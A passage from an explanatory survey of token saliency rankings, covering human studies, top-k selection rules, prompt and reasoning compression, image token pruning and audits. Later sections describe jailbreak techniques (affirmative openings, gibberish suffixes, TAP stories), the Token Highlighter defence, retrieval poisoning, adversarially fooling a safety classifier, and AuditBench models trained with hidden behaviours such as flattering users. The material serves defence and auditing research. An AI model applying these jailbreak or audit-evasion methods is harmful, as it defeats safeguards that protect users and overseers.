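Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Showing each score as a bar separate from the text removed the effect of word length, since every word had the same space for its bar, but left most of the other distortions in place. Adjusting the colours in advance to cancel the expected errors stopped the drift over time but introduced a new distortion related to word length. For a reader who mainly needs the ranking of the words, a bar chart or a plain list with numbers is probably safer than shading.

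### Do highlights help people?

Readers who understand a ranking correctly may still be unable to use it. Guided Grad-CAM was moderately useful for telling people which object a map was for, and contrastive text maps improved people's guesses about a model's word choice by only a few percentage points. More recent studies have mostly asked people what they think of highlights.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a website that explains language models in three ways, one of them a heatmap of token scores. The 18 computer science students who tried it rated the heatmap page below the other two, and its median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use was the lowest in the study. The students still answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, and even the beginners scored 95%. Each page also included an explanation written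 by another model, so the results don't show how much the students learned from the heatmap itself.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared highlighted words with written explanations in a system that detects fake reviews. The 166 participants trusted the written explanations more and found them easier to understand, more satisfying, more persuasive and more helpful for making decisions.

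Classifications of fake reviews are hard to explain by highlighting words, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same words. People judge reviews by qualities such as the amount of detail and whether the story is coherent, which no single word can show. But Naveed and colleagues had based the written explanations on ten people's accounts of how they spot a fake. An explanation that repeats the reader's own reasoning will sound convincing, whether or not it describes how the classifier works. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show that anyone became better at spotting fake reviews.

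In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), programmers were more positive about highlights. Most found that scores for parts of the input helped them understand and check a model's output, and they considered the scores faithful. A minority noticed that the highlights didn't match what they thought was important. The finding on usefulness is valuable, but programmers who called the scores faithful were really judging how plausible they looked.

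Highlights may be most useful for directing the reader's attention. Sun points to recent work that uses them to flag faulty reasoning or to help people correct a model's false statements. In such tasks the reader checks the highlighted passage against the facts, so a poor highlight wastes some time but needn't lead to a wrong conclusion.

### What no highlight can show

Some information is missing from even a perfectly faithful set of scores. As Feng and colleagues observe, a heatmap suggests that the model adds up a weight for each word, which is true of very few language models. Consider three classifiers that respond differently to two damning words:

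| Words present | Either word is enough | Both words are needed | Each word adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A review containing both words gets the same highlights from all three classifiers. The scores are correct in each case, but they don't show how the words work together. Deleting one word does show this, because the output then stays at 1, drops to 0 or drops to 0.5, depending on the classifier. Methods that score combinations of words can also distinguish the three, but their results can't be shown with one colour per word.

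A ranking also doesn't show whether the order of the tokens in the text matters. Under the planted rule in which the order of "#0" and "#1" decides the label, a perfect ranking puts both tokens at the top whichever comes first. The reader would have to compare several reviews to notice that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot, from a dozen highlighted examples, even a simple rule about grammar and position, such as two nouns joined by "and" at a certain place in the text.

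Highlights also can't mark something that isn't in the input. If a spam filter flags messages because they lack a greeting, there is no token to highlight. The missing greeting may show up only as low scores scattered over the rest of the message.

Finding the rule takes an experiment. The highlights can suggest a guess, such as "the first special token decides the label", which the analyst can test by editing some texts in ways that should change the label if the guess is right. If swapping "#0" and "#1" reverses the label in nearly every review, the guess is probably right. If the label stays the same, the model is using those tokens in some other way, even if they are strongly highlighted.

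## Selecting the top tokens and using them

Most uses of a token ranking need only part of the list. An analyst might show a person the top few words, delete the low-ranked ones to shorten a prompt, or weaken the top ones because they look like an attack. The results depend on where the analyst cuts the list. To know whether the ranking helped, the analyst has to compare the selected tokens with the same number chosen at random.

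### Where to cut the list

There are four common rules. One can keep a fixed number of tokens, a fixed share of the text, every token above a score threshold, or as many top tokens as it takes to reach a chosen share of the total score. Suppose a classifier labels "The film is unwatchable. 3 out of 10." as negative, and a method gives the words these scores, which add up to 1:

| 3 | 10 | unwatchable | out | of | film | is | The |
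|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The next table applies each rule to this review, and then to two texts in which every word has the same score.

| Rule | This review | 8 equal words | 80 equal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three words | 3, 10, unwatchable | 3 words | 3 words |
| Top 25% of words | 3, 10 | 2 words | 20 words |
| Scores above 0.05 | 3, 10, unwatchable, out, of | 8 words | 0 words |
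| 80% of the total score | 3, 10, unwatchable, out | 7 words | 64 words |

Selecting a fixed number of top tokens suits a human reader, who has time for only so many words. For compression, a fixed share of the input works well because the reduction in length is known in advance. Both rules select tokens even when none stands out.

A threshold can select no words at all, which is useful if most texts contain nothing worth reporting. But it needs scores that are comparable across texts. Here the scores in each text add up to 1, so they shrink as the text gets longer. If all words score equally, each scores 0.125 in an 8-word text and 0.0125 in an 80-word text, and a threshold between those values selects every word in the first text and none in the second.

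The share-of-total rule adapts to how concentrated the scores are, but it doesn't work when some scores are negative. If three tokens score 5, 4 and −6, the total is 3, and the first token makes up 167% of it. The analyst can apply the rule to only the positive scores, in which case the first token makes up 5/9, or 56%, of the total.

The phrase "top-k tokens" can refer to tokens chosen without saliency scores. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, for example, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked another language model to pick the important tokens.

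### Searching for a model's failures

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) used highlights to help people find a safety classifier's mistakes. The classifier was meant to catch any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors tried to write passages that clearly described an injury but the classifier scored below 0.05, which indicated that an injury was very unlikely.

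The researchers gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and offered replacements for any token the contractor clicked on. A language model proposed the replacements, and the tool sorted them by how far each one lowered the classifier's score. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
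|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After training on earlier failures | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by 35% and 41%, but Ziegler and colleagues didn't test the two features separately, so it's unclear how much the highlighting contributed. The replacement list may well have helped more, because it showed how the classifier responded to each possible edit, while the highlighting only estimated which words were worth editing. A misleading highlight did little harm, since the contractor could easily check the score of an edited passage.

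This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the classifier was small by current standards. More recently, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, looked for the words in a prompt that lead a language model to write something toxic. They ran each prompt 100 times and counted the toxic outputs. They then masked words with underscores and searched for small sets of words whose absence brought the count down to a threshold of 5 in 100. The threshold applies to the measured effect of removing words, so it doesn't depend on the scale of any score.

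One prompt about the news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag led a Llama model to write toxic text in 9 of 100 runs. Masking "Under", the first word, reduced the count to 0, and masking "call" reduced it to 1. Masking any one of several other words had a similar effect. The toxic outputs therefore seem to have depended on the exact wording of the whole prompt rather than on "Under" alone.

To test whether such words help people find new failures, Goethals and colleagues had another model write prompts around sets of five words. Ordinary prompts from the dataset led the model OLMo to write toxic text 0.6% of the time. The rate was 2.3% for prompts built on random words from the worst prompts and 3.0% for prompts built on words from the explanations. Most of the increase therefore came from using words from the worst prompts, even when they were picked at random. With 100 samples per group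 and standard deviations of about 14 and 16 percentage points, the remaining 0.7-point gap could easily be chance.

Developers can also use rankings to debug their own prompts, as in the case of the quiche recommendation, but a more sensible saliency map doesn't guarantee a better output. In another case from Tenney and colleagues, a model set up a mathematics problem correctly but got the calculation wrong, and the saliency map was spread evenly over all the earlier answers. The developer guessed that the calculation notes in the prompt were distracting the model and deleted them. The new map was concentrated on the right numbers, but the model still got the answer wrong.

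### Finding shortcuts the model has learned

A word that keeps appearing in the explanations of different texts may be a cue the model learned in training. Goethals and colleagues looked for such cues in stories that language models wrote from news headlines. A separate classifier judged whether each story leaned to the political right. The researchers compared how often each word appeared in explanations with how often it appeared in the headlines, so that words didn't top the list merely by being common. Words such as "Netanyahu", "Trump" and "IMF" stood out for both models they studied.

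They then tested the top 20 words for OLMo on headlines they had not yet analysed:

| Headlines | Right-leaning stories |
|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 38.3% |
| 100 with the most top-20 words | 49.8% |
| The same 100, with synonyms for those words | 31.4% |

The first two rows alone would be weak evidence, because headlines about Netanyahu or Trump differ in topic from random ones. In the third row, the topic stays mostly the same but the wording changes, for example from "Netanyahu" to "Israeli prime minister". The drop to 31.4% suggests that the model responded to the words themselves. A stronger test would also have replaced an equal number of other words in the same headlines.

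Goethals and colleagues did include this kind of control in a study of sentences that made stories negative. The average negativity score was 0.39 with the original prompts, 0.31 after they paraphrased random sentences and 0.28 after they paraphrased the sentences from the explanations. Paraphrasing random sentences therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement that came from paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations.

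Unlike the Grad-CAM study of doctors and nurses, neither of these studies traced a cue back to the training data.

### Shortening prompts

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so a shorter prompt costs less. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) deletes the lowest-ranked tokens and keeps the rest in their original order. To keep k% of n tokens, it rounds k × n / 100 up to a whole number. In the paper's example, keeping 35% of the 11-token review "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" leaves the 4 tokens "movie good liked much".

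GlobEnc or DecompX ranks the tokens by their influence in a BERT model with 110 million parameters. The shortened prompt then goes to a much larger model. The scores reflect only what BERT relied on, so the method assumes that the larger model needs the same tokens.

The table shows the results when half the tokens remain. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Where random or bottom tokens have two figures, they come from the GlobEnc and DecompX versions of the test.

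| Task and model | Full prompt | Top half, GlobEnc | Top half, DecompX | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, o3-mini | 95.7 | 93.2 | 64.1 | 88.6 / 89.3 | 62.6 / 69.6 |
| Common-sense questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 88.0 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 71.3 / 73.4 | 62.5 / 67.0 |
| Mathematics, o3-mini | 96.1 | 33.2 | 53.3 | 5.8 / 1.1 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Summaries, GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.223 / 0.223 | 0.084 / 0.192 |

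GlobEnc's ranking clearly helped with common-sense questions. On sentiment, it kept accuracy close to that of the full prompt, but a random half of the tokens did nearly as well. DecompX did far worse on sentiment, where its top half gave lower accuracy than a random half or even its own bottom half. For summaries, GlobEnc did worse than random selection. Evidently, a method that does well in faithfulness tests on BERT won't necessarily pick top tokens that are useful to another model.

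In mathematics, both rankings beat random selection by a wide margin, but the results were too poor to use. With 80% of the tokens kept, o3-mini scored 72.4% using GlobEnc and 85.0% using DecompX, compared with 92.0% using LLMLingua-2, a model trained specifically to decide which tokens to drop from a prompt.

Raiyan and colleagues offer a formula that helps explain why mathematics suffers most. If one deletes q tokens, then:

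extra error ≤ C × (sum of the deleted scores) + (γ / 2) × q(q − 1)

Here C converts scores into harm, and γ is the most extra harm that deleting two tokens together can cause, beyond the harm of deleting each alone. Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens keeps the first term as small as possible. Ranking can't reduce the second term, which counts pairs of deleted tokens, because the number of pairs depends only on how many tokens are deleted. Deleting 10 tokens makes 45 pairs, and deleting 100 makes 4,950. In a mathematics problem, many tokens, such as a number and its unit, are useful only together.

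The formula holds only if each token's score is an upper limit on the harm caused by deleting it. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge they didn't check this for the models that read the shortened prompts. They also point out that the method might delete a "not", a numerical limit or a safety instruction, and advise against using it on prompts in which every condition matters.

The results with random tokens suggest that models can do well on these tests even when the tokens are poorly chosen. Given the lowest-ranked 80% of tokens, o3-mini still classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that some of the test questions were in the models' training data, but concede that the models may simply be robust to missing words.

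### Shortening a model's reasoning

Models that reason step by step can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, present MIST, a method for teaching a model to write less. Unlike FrugalPrompt, it scores the tokens inside the model that will use the result:

1. The model solves training problems, and the researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
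2. They score every token of the reasoning and keep the top 50% to 90%.
3. They train the model on the shortened solutions.
4. The model then solves new problems and decides for itself how much to write.

Each score combines the two meanings of importance from the hate speech example, necessity and sufficiency:

necessity = log p(answer with full reasoning) − log p(answer with the token's internal vectors set to zero)

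sufficiency = log p(answer with only the token's internal vectors added) − log p(answer without reasoning)

For instance, zeroing the vectors for "120" might lower the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.4, which gives a necessity of 0.69. Adding them to a run without reasoning might raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.15, which gives a sufficiency of 0.41.

Measuring these effects exactly would take separate runs for every token, so MIST estimates them with gradients, using one backward pass for each kind of score. It estimates necessity as gradient × input, applied to the vectors inside each layer. MIST then averages over the layers, giving more weight to those that push the model toward the answer, and combines the two scores in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4.

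The necessity and sufficiency scores are highest for different tokens. On 100 mathematics solutions, their average rank correlation was −0.07, and their top 30% of tokens overlapped by 28%, about what two random selections would give. In a solution that multiplies $4 by 30 to get $120, the numbers scored high on necessity, while words about buying and spending, the currency and the equals sign scored high on sufficiency. On a harder set of problems, using sufficiency alone lowered accuracy by up to 7.5 points, and using necessity alone lowered it by up to 3.4.

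The next table compares MIST with other ways of scoring tokens. The training procedure was the same for every method, so the differences come from the choice of tokens. TokenSkip takes its scores from LLMLingua-2, a separate model. Changes are relative to training on the full solutions and are averaged over five amounts of shortening.

| Scores | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Length | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 | Length |
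|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4% | −21.3% | +1.2% | −10.6% |
| TokenSkip | −4.3% | −20.0% | −2.3% | −13.8% |
| Gradient norm at one layer | −11.9% | −8.9% | −3.8% | −7.2% |
| Attention rollout | −35.1% | −21.4% | −2.6% | −8.0% |

The ranking mattered on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Attention rollout shortened the answers as much as MIST did but reduced accuracy far more, possibly because it dropped more of the numbers. In a smaller Qwen model's solutions, MIST kept 75% of the numbers when it kept half of all tokens, while attention rollout kept 22%.

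The models wrote only 11% to 21% less, and on MATH-500 TokenSkip shortened the answers more than MIST did. Zhao and colleagues tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. MIST needs the right answer to compute its scores, so it can prepare training data but can't identify which tokens matter in a new problem.

### Choosing image tokens

Models that answer questions about pictures turn each picture into many tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576, while a question may have only a few dozen. In *Token Sequence Compression for Efficient Multimodal Computing*, Omri, Shroff and Tambe (2025) tried to keep only the image tokens that matter for the question. They scored each one by the attention it received from the question's tokens in the first layer.

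The heatmaps barely changed with the question, although a working method should rank the tokens differently for "What colour is the car?" and "How many people are there?" They also tended to miss the parts of the picture a person would consider informative, and the rankings varied from layer to layer. Omri and colleagues conclude that some image tokens attract attention whatever the question.

The next table shows how well LLaVA-1.5 answered questions with 128 image tokens. FastV and SparseVLM are earlier methods that rank image tokens by attention. GQA has questions about the contents of a picture, POPE has questions about whether an object is present, and TextVQA has questions about text in the picture.

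| Image tokens kept | GQA | POPE | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 61.9 | 85.9 | 58.2 |
| Random | 57.2 | 80.9 | 50.7 |
| FastV | 49.6 | 59.6 | 50.6 |
| SparseVLM | 56.0 | 80.5 | 54.9 |
| Averages of similar tokens | 58.8 | 86.1 | 55.3 |

Random selection matched or beat both attention rankings on GQA and POPE. On TextVQA, SparseVLM did clearly better than random selection, perhaps because the text in an image may occupy only a few tokens, which random selection can easily miss.

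In the last row, Omri and colleagues grouped tokens with similar embeddings and replaced each group with its average, without using a ranking. This works well because neighbouring patches of a picture often contain much the same information. A plain top-k rule doesn't account for this repetition, so most of the tokens it keeps may be near-copies of one patch. The researchers also tried keeping the tokens with the highest attention scores from every group. This gave much better results than a single ranking of the whole picture, but averaging each group did better still.

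### Weakening suspicious parts of a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Successful jailbreaks often make the model begin with an agreement such as "Sure, here is". Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) use this pattern to defend the model in *Token Highlighter*. They compute the gradient of the log-probability of the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." with respect to each prompt token's embedding, and rank the tokens by gradient norm. They then shrink the embeddings of the top 25%, to 30% of their size for the model Vicuna and 50% for Llama 2, and the model answers the altered prompt.

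They compared this with shrinking the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The success rates below are averages over six kinds of attack. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over an older model's answers.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed, Vicuna | Win rate, Vicuna | Attacks that succeed, Llama 2 | Win rate, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 77.2% | 11.5% | 76.3% |
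| Shrink random tokens | 55.0% | 74.3% | 3.0% | 77.5% |
| Shrink top-ranked tokens | 14.2% | 69.8% | 1.8% | 74.7% |

On Vicuna, most of the protection came from using the ranking to choose which tokens to shrink, though this made ordinary answers somewhat worse. On Llama 2, shrinking random tokens stopped nearly as many attacks as shrinking the top-ranked ones. The defence worked best against attacks with a recognisable trick. For example, it cut the success rate of attacks that add a string of gibberish to the end of the prompt from 87% to 14%. Against TAP, which rewrites a harmful request as a fluent story, the success rate fell only from 63% to 38%.

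The amount of shrinking also matters. When Hu and colleagues shrank Vicuna's top tokens to 50% instead of 30%, 59.7% of attacks succeeded, a higher rate than when they shrank random tokens to 30%. Attackers who knew about the defence raised their success rate on Vicuna by up to 10 percentage points. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how the defence would work on current models.

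The rule selects a fixed share of the text, a quarter of every prompt, so the highlights can't show whether a prompt is an attack. Hu and colleagues found that in harmless questions the rule selected words like "How" and "Please" or the question mark. Gradient norms also measure only the size of a token's influence, not its direction, so the defence may weaken a word that was making the model refuse.

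IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* offers the method as a tool for examining prompts. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) adapts the same score to look for false answers an attacker planted in documents a model retrieves, and selects a fixed number of tokens instead of a share of the text.

### What each use demands of a ranking

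A person searching for failures can tolerate a poor ranking because each suggestion is quick and easy to check. Suppose a ranking points to a real weakness in 60% of texts. If the texts are independent, someone who tries three has a 94% chance of finding at least one weakness.

Compression requires more evidence, because nobody checks each deletion. The developer needs to know that the shortened text works for the task and that the ranking does better than random or evenly spaced selection. Good average accuracy is enough for sorting film reviews but not for a prompt in which losing one "not" would reverse an instruction. A defence has to work against people trying to defeat it, without affecting ordinary requests.

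Audits need the most reliable ranking, because the auditor may conclude that a model does not rely on something. If the ranking misses the hidden cue in 40% of the models that have one, an auditor who trusts it will wrongly clear those models. The ranking may miss a cue because of saturation, a bad baseline or a developer who has altered the gradients.

Even accurate evidence may not help an audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and asked an AI investigator to identify the behaviours. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. One tool that altered the model's internal values to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

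That comparison didn't include a ranking of input tokens, so how much one would help is unknown. But several tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone didn't help the investigator. It sometimes made little use of them, mistook noise for evidence or didn't work out what the evidence meant. A token ranking could fail in the same ways, so a good score in a deletion test is not enough to show that it would improve an audit.
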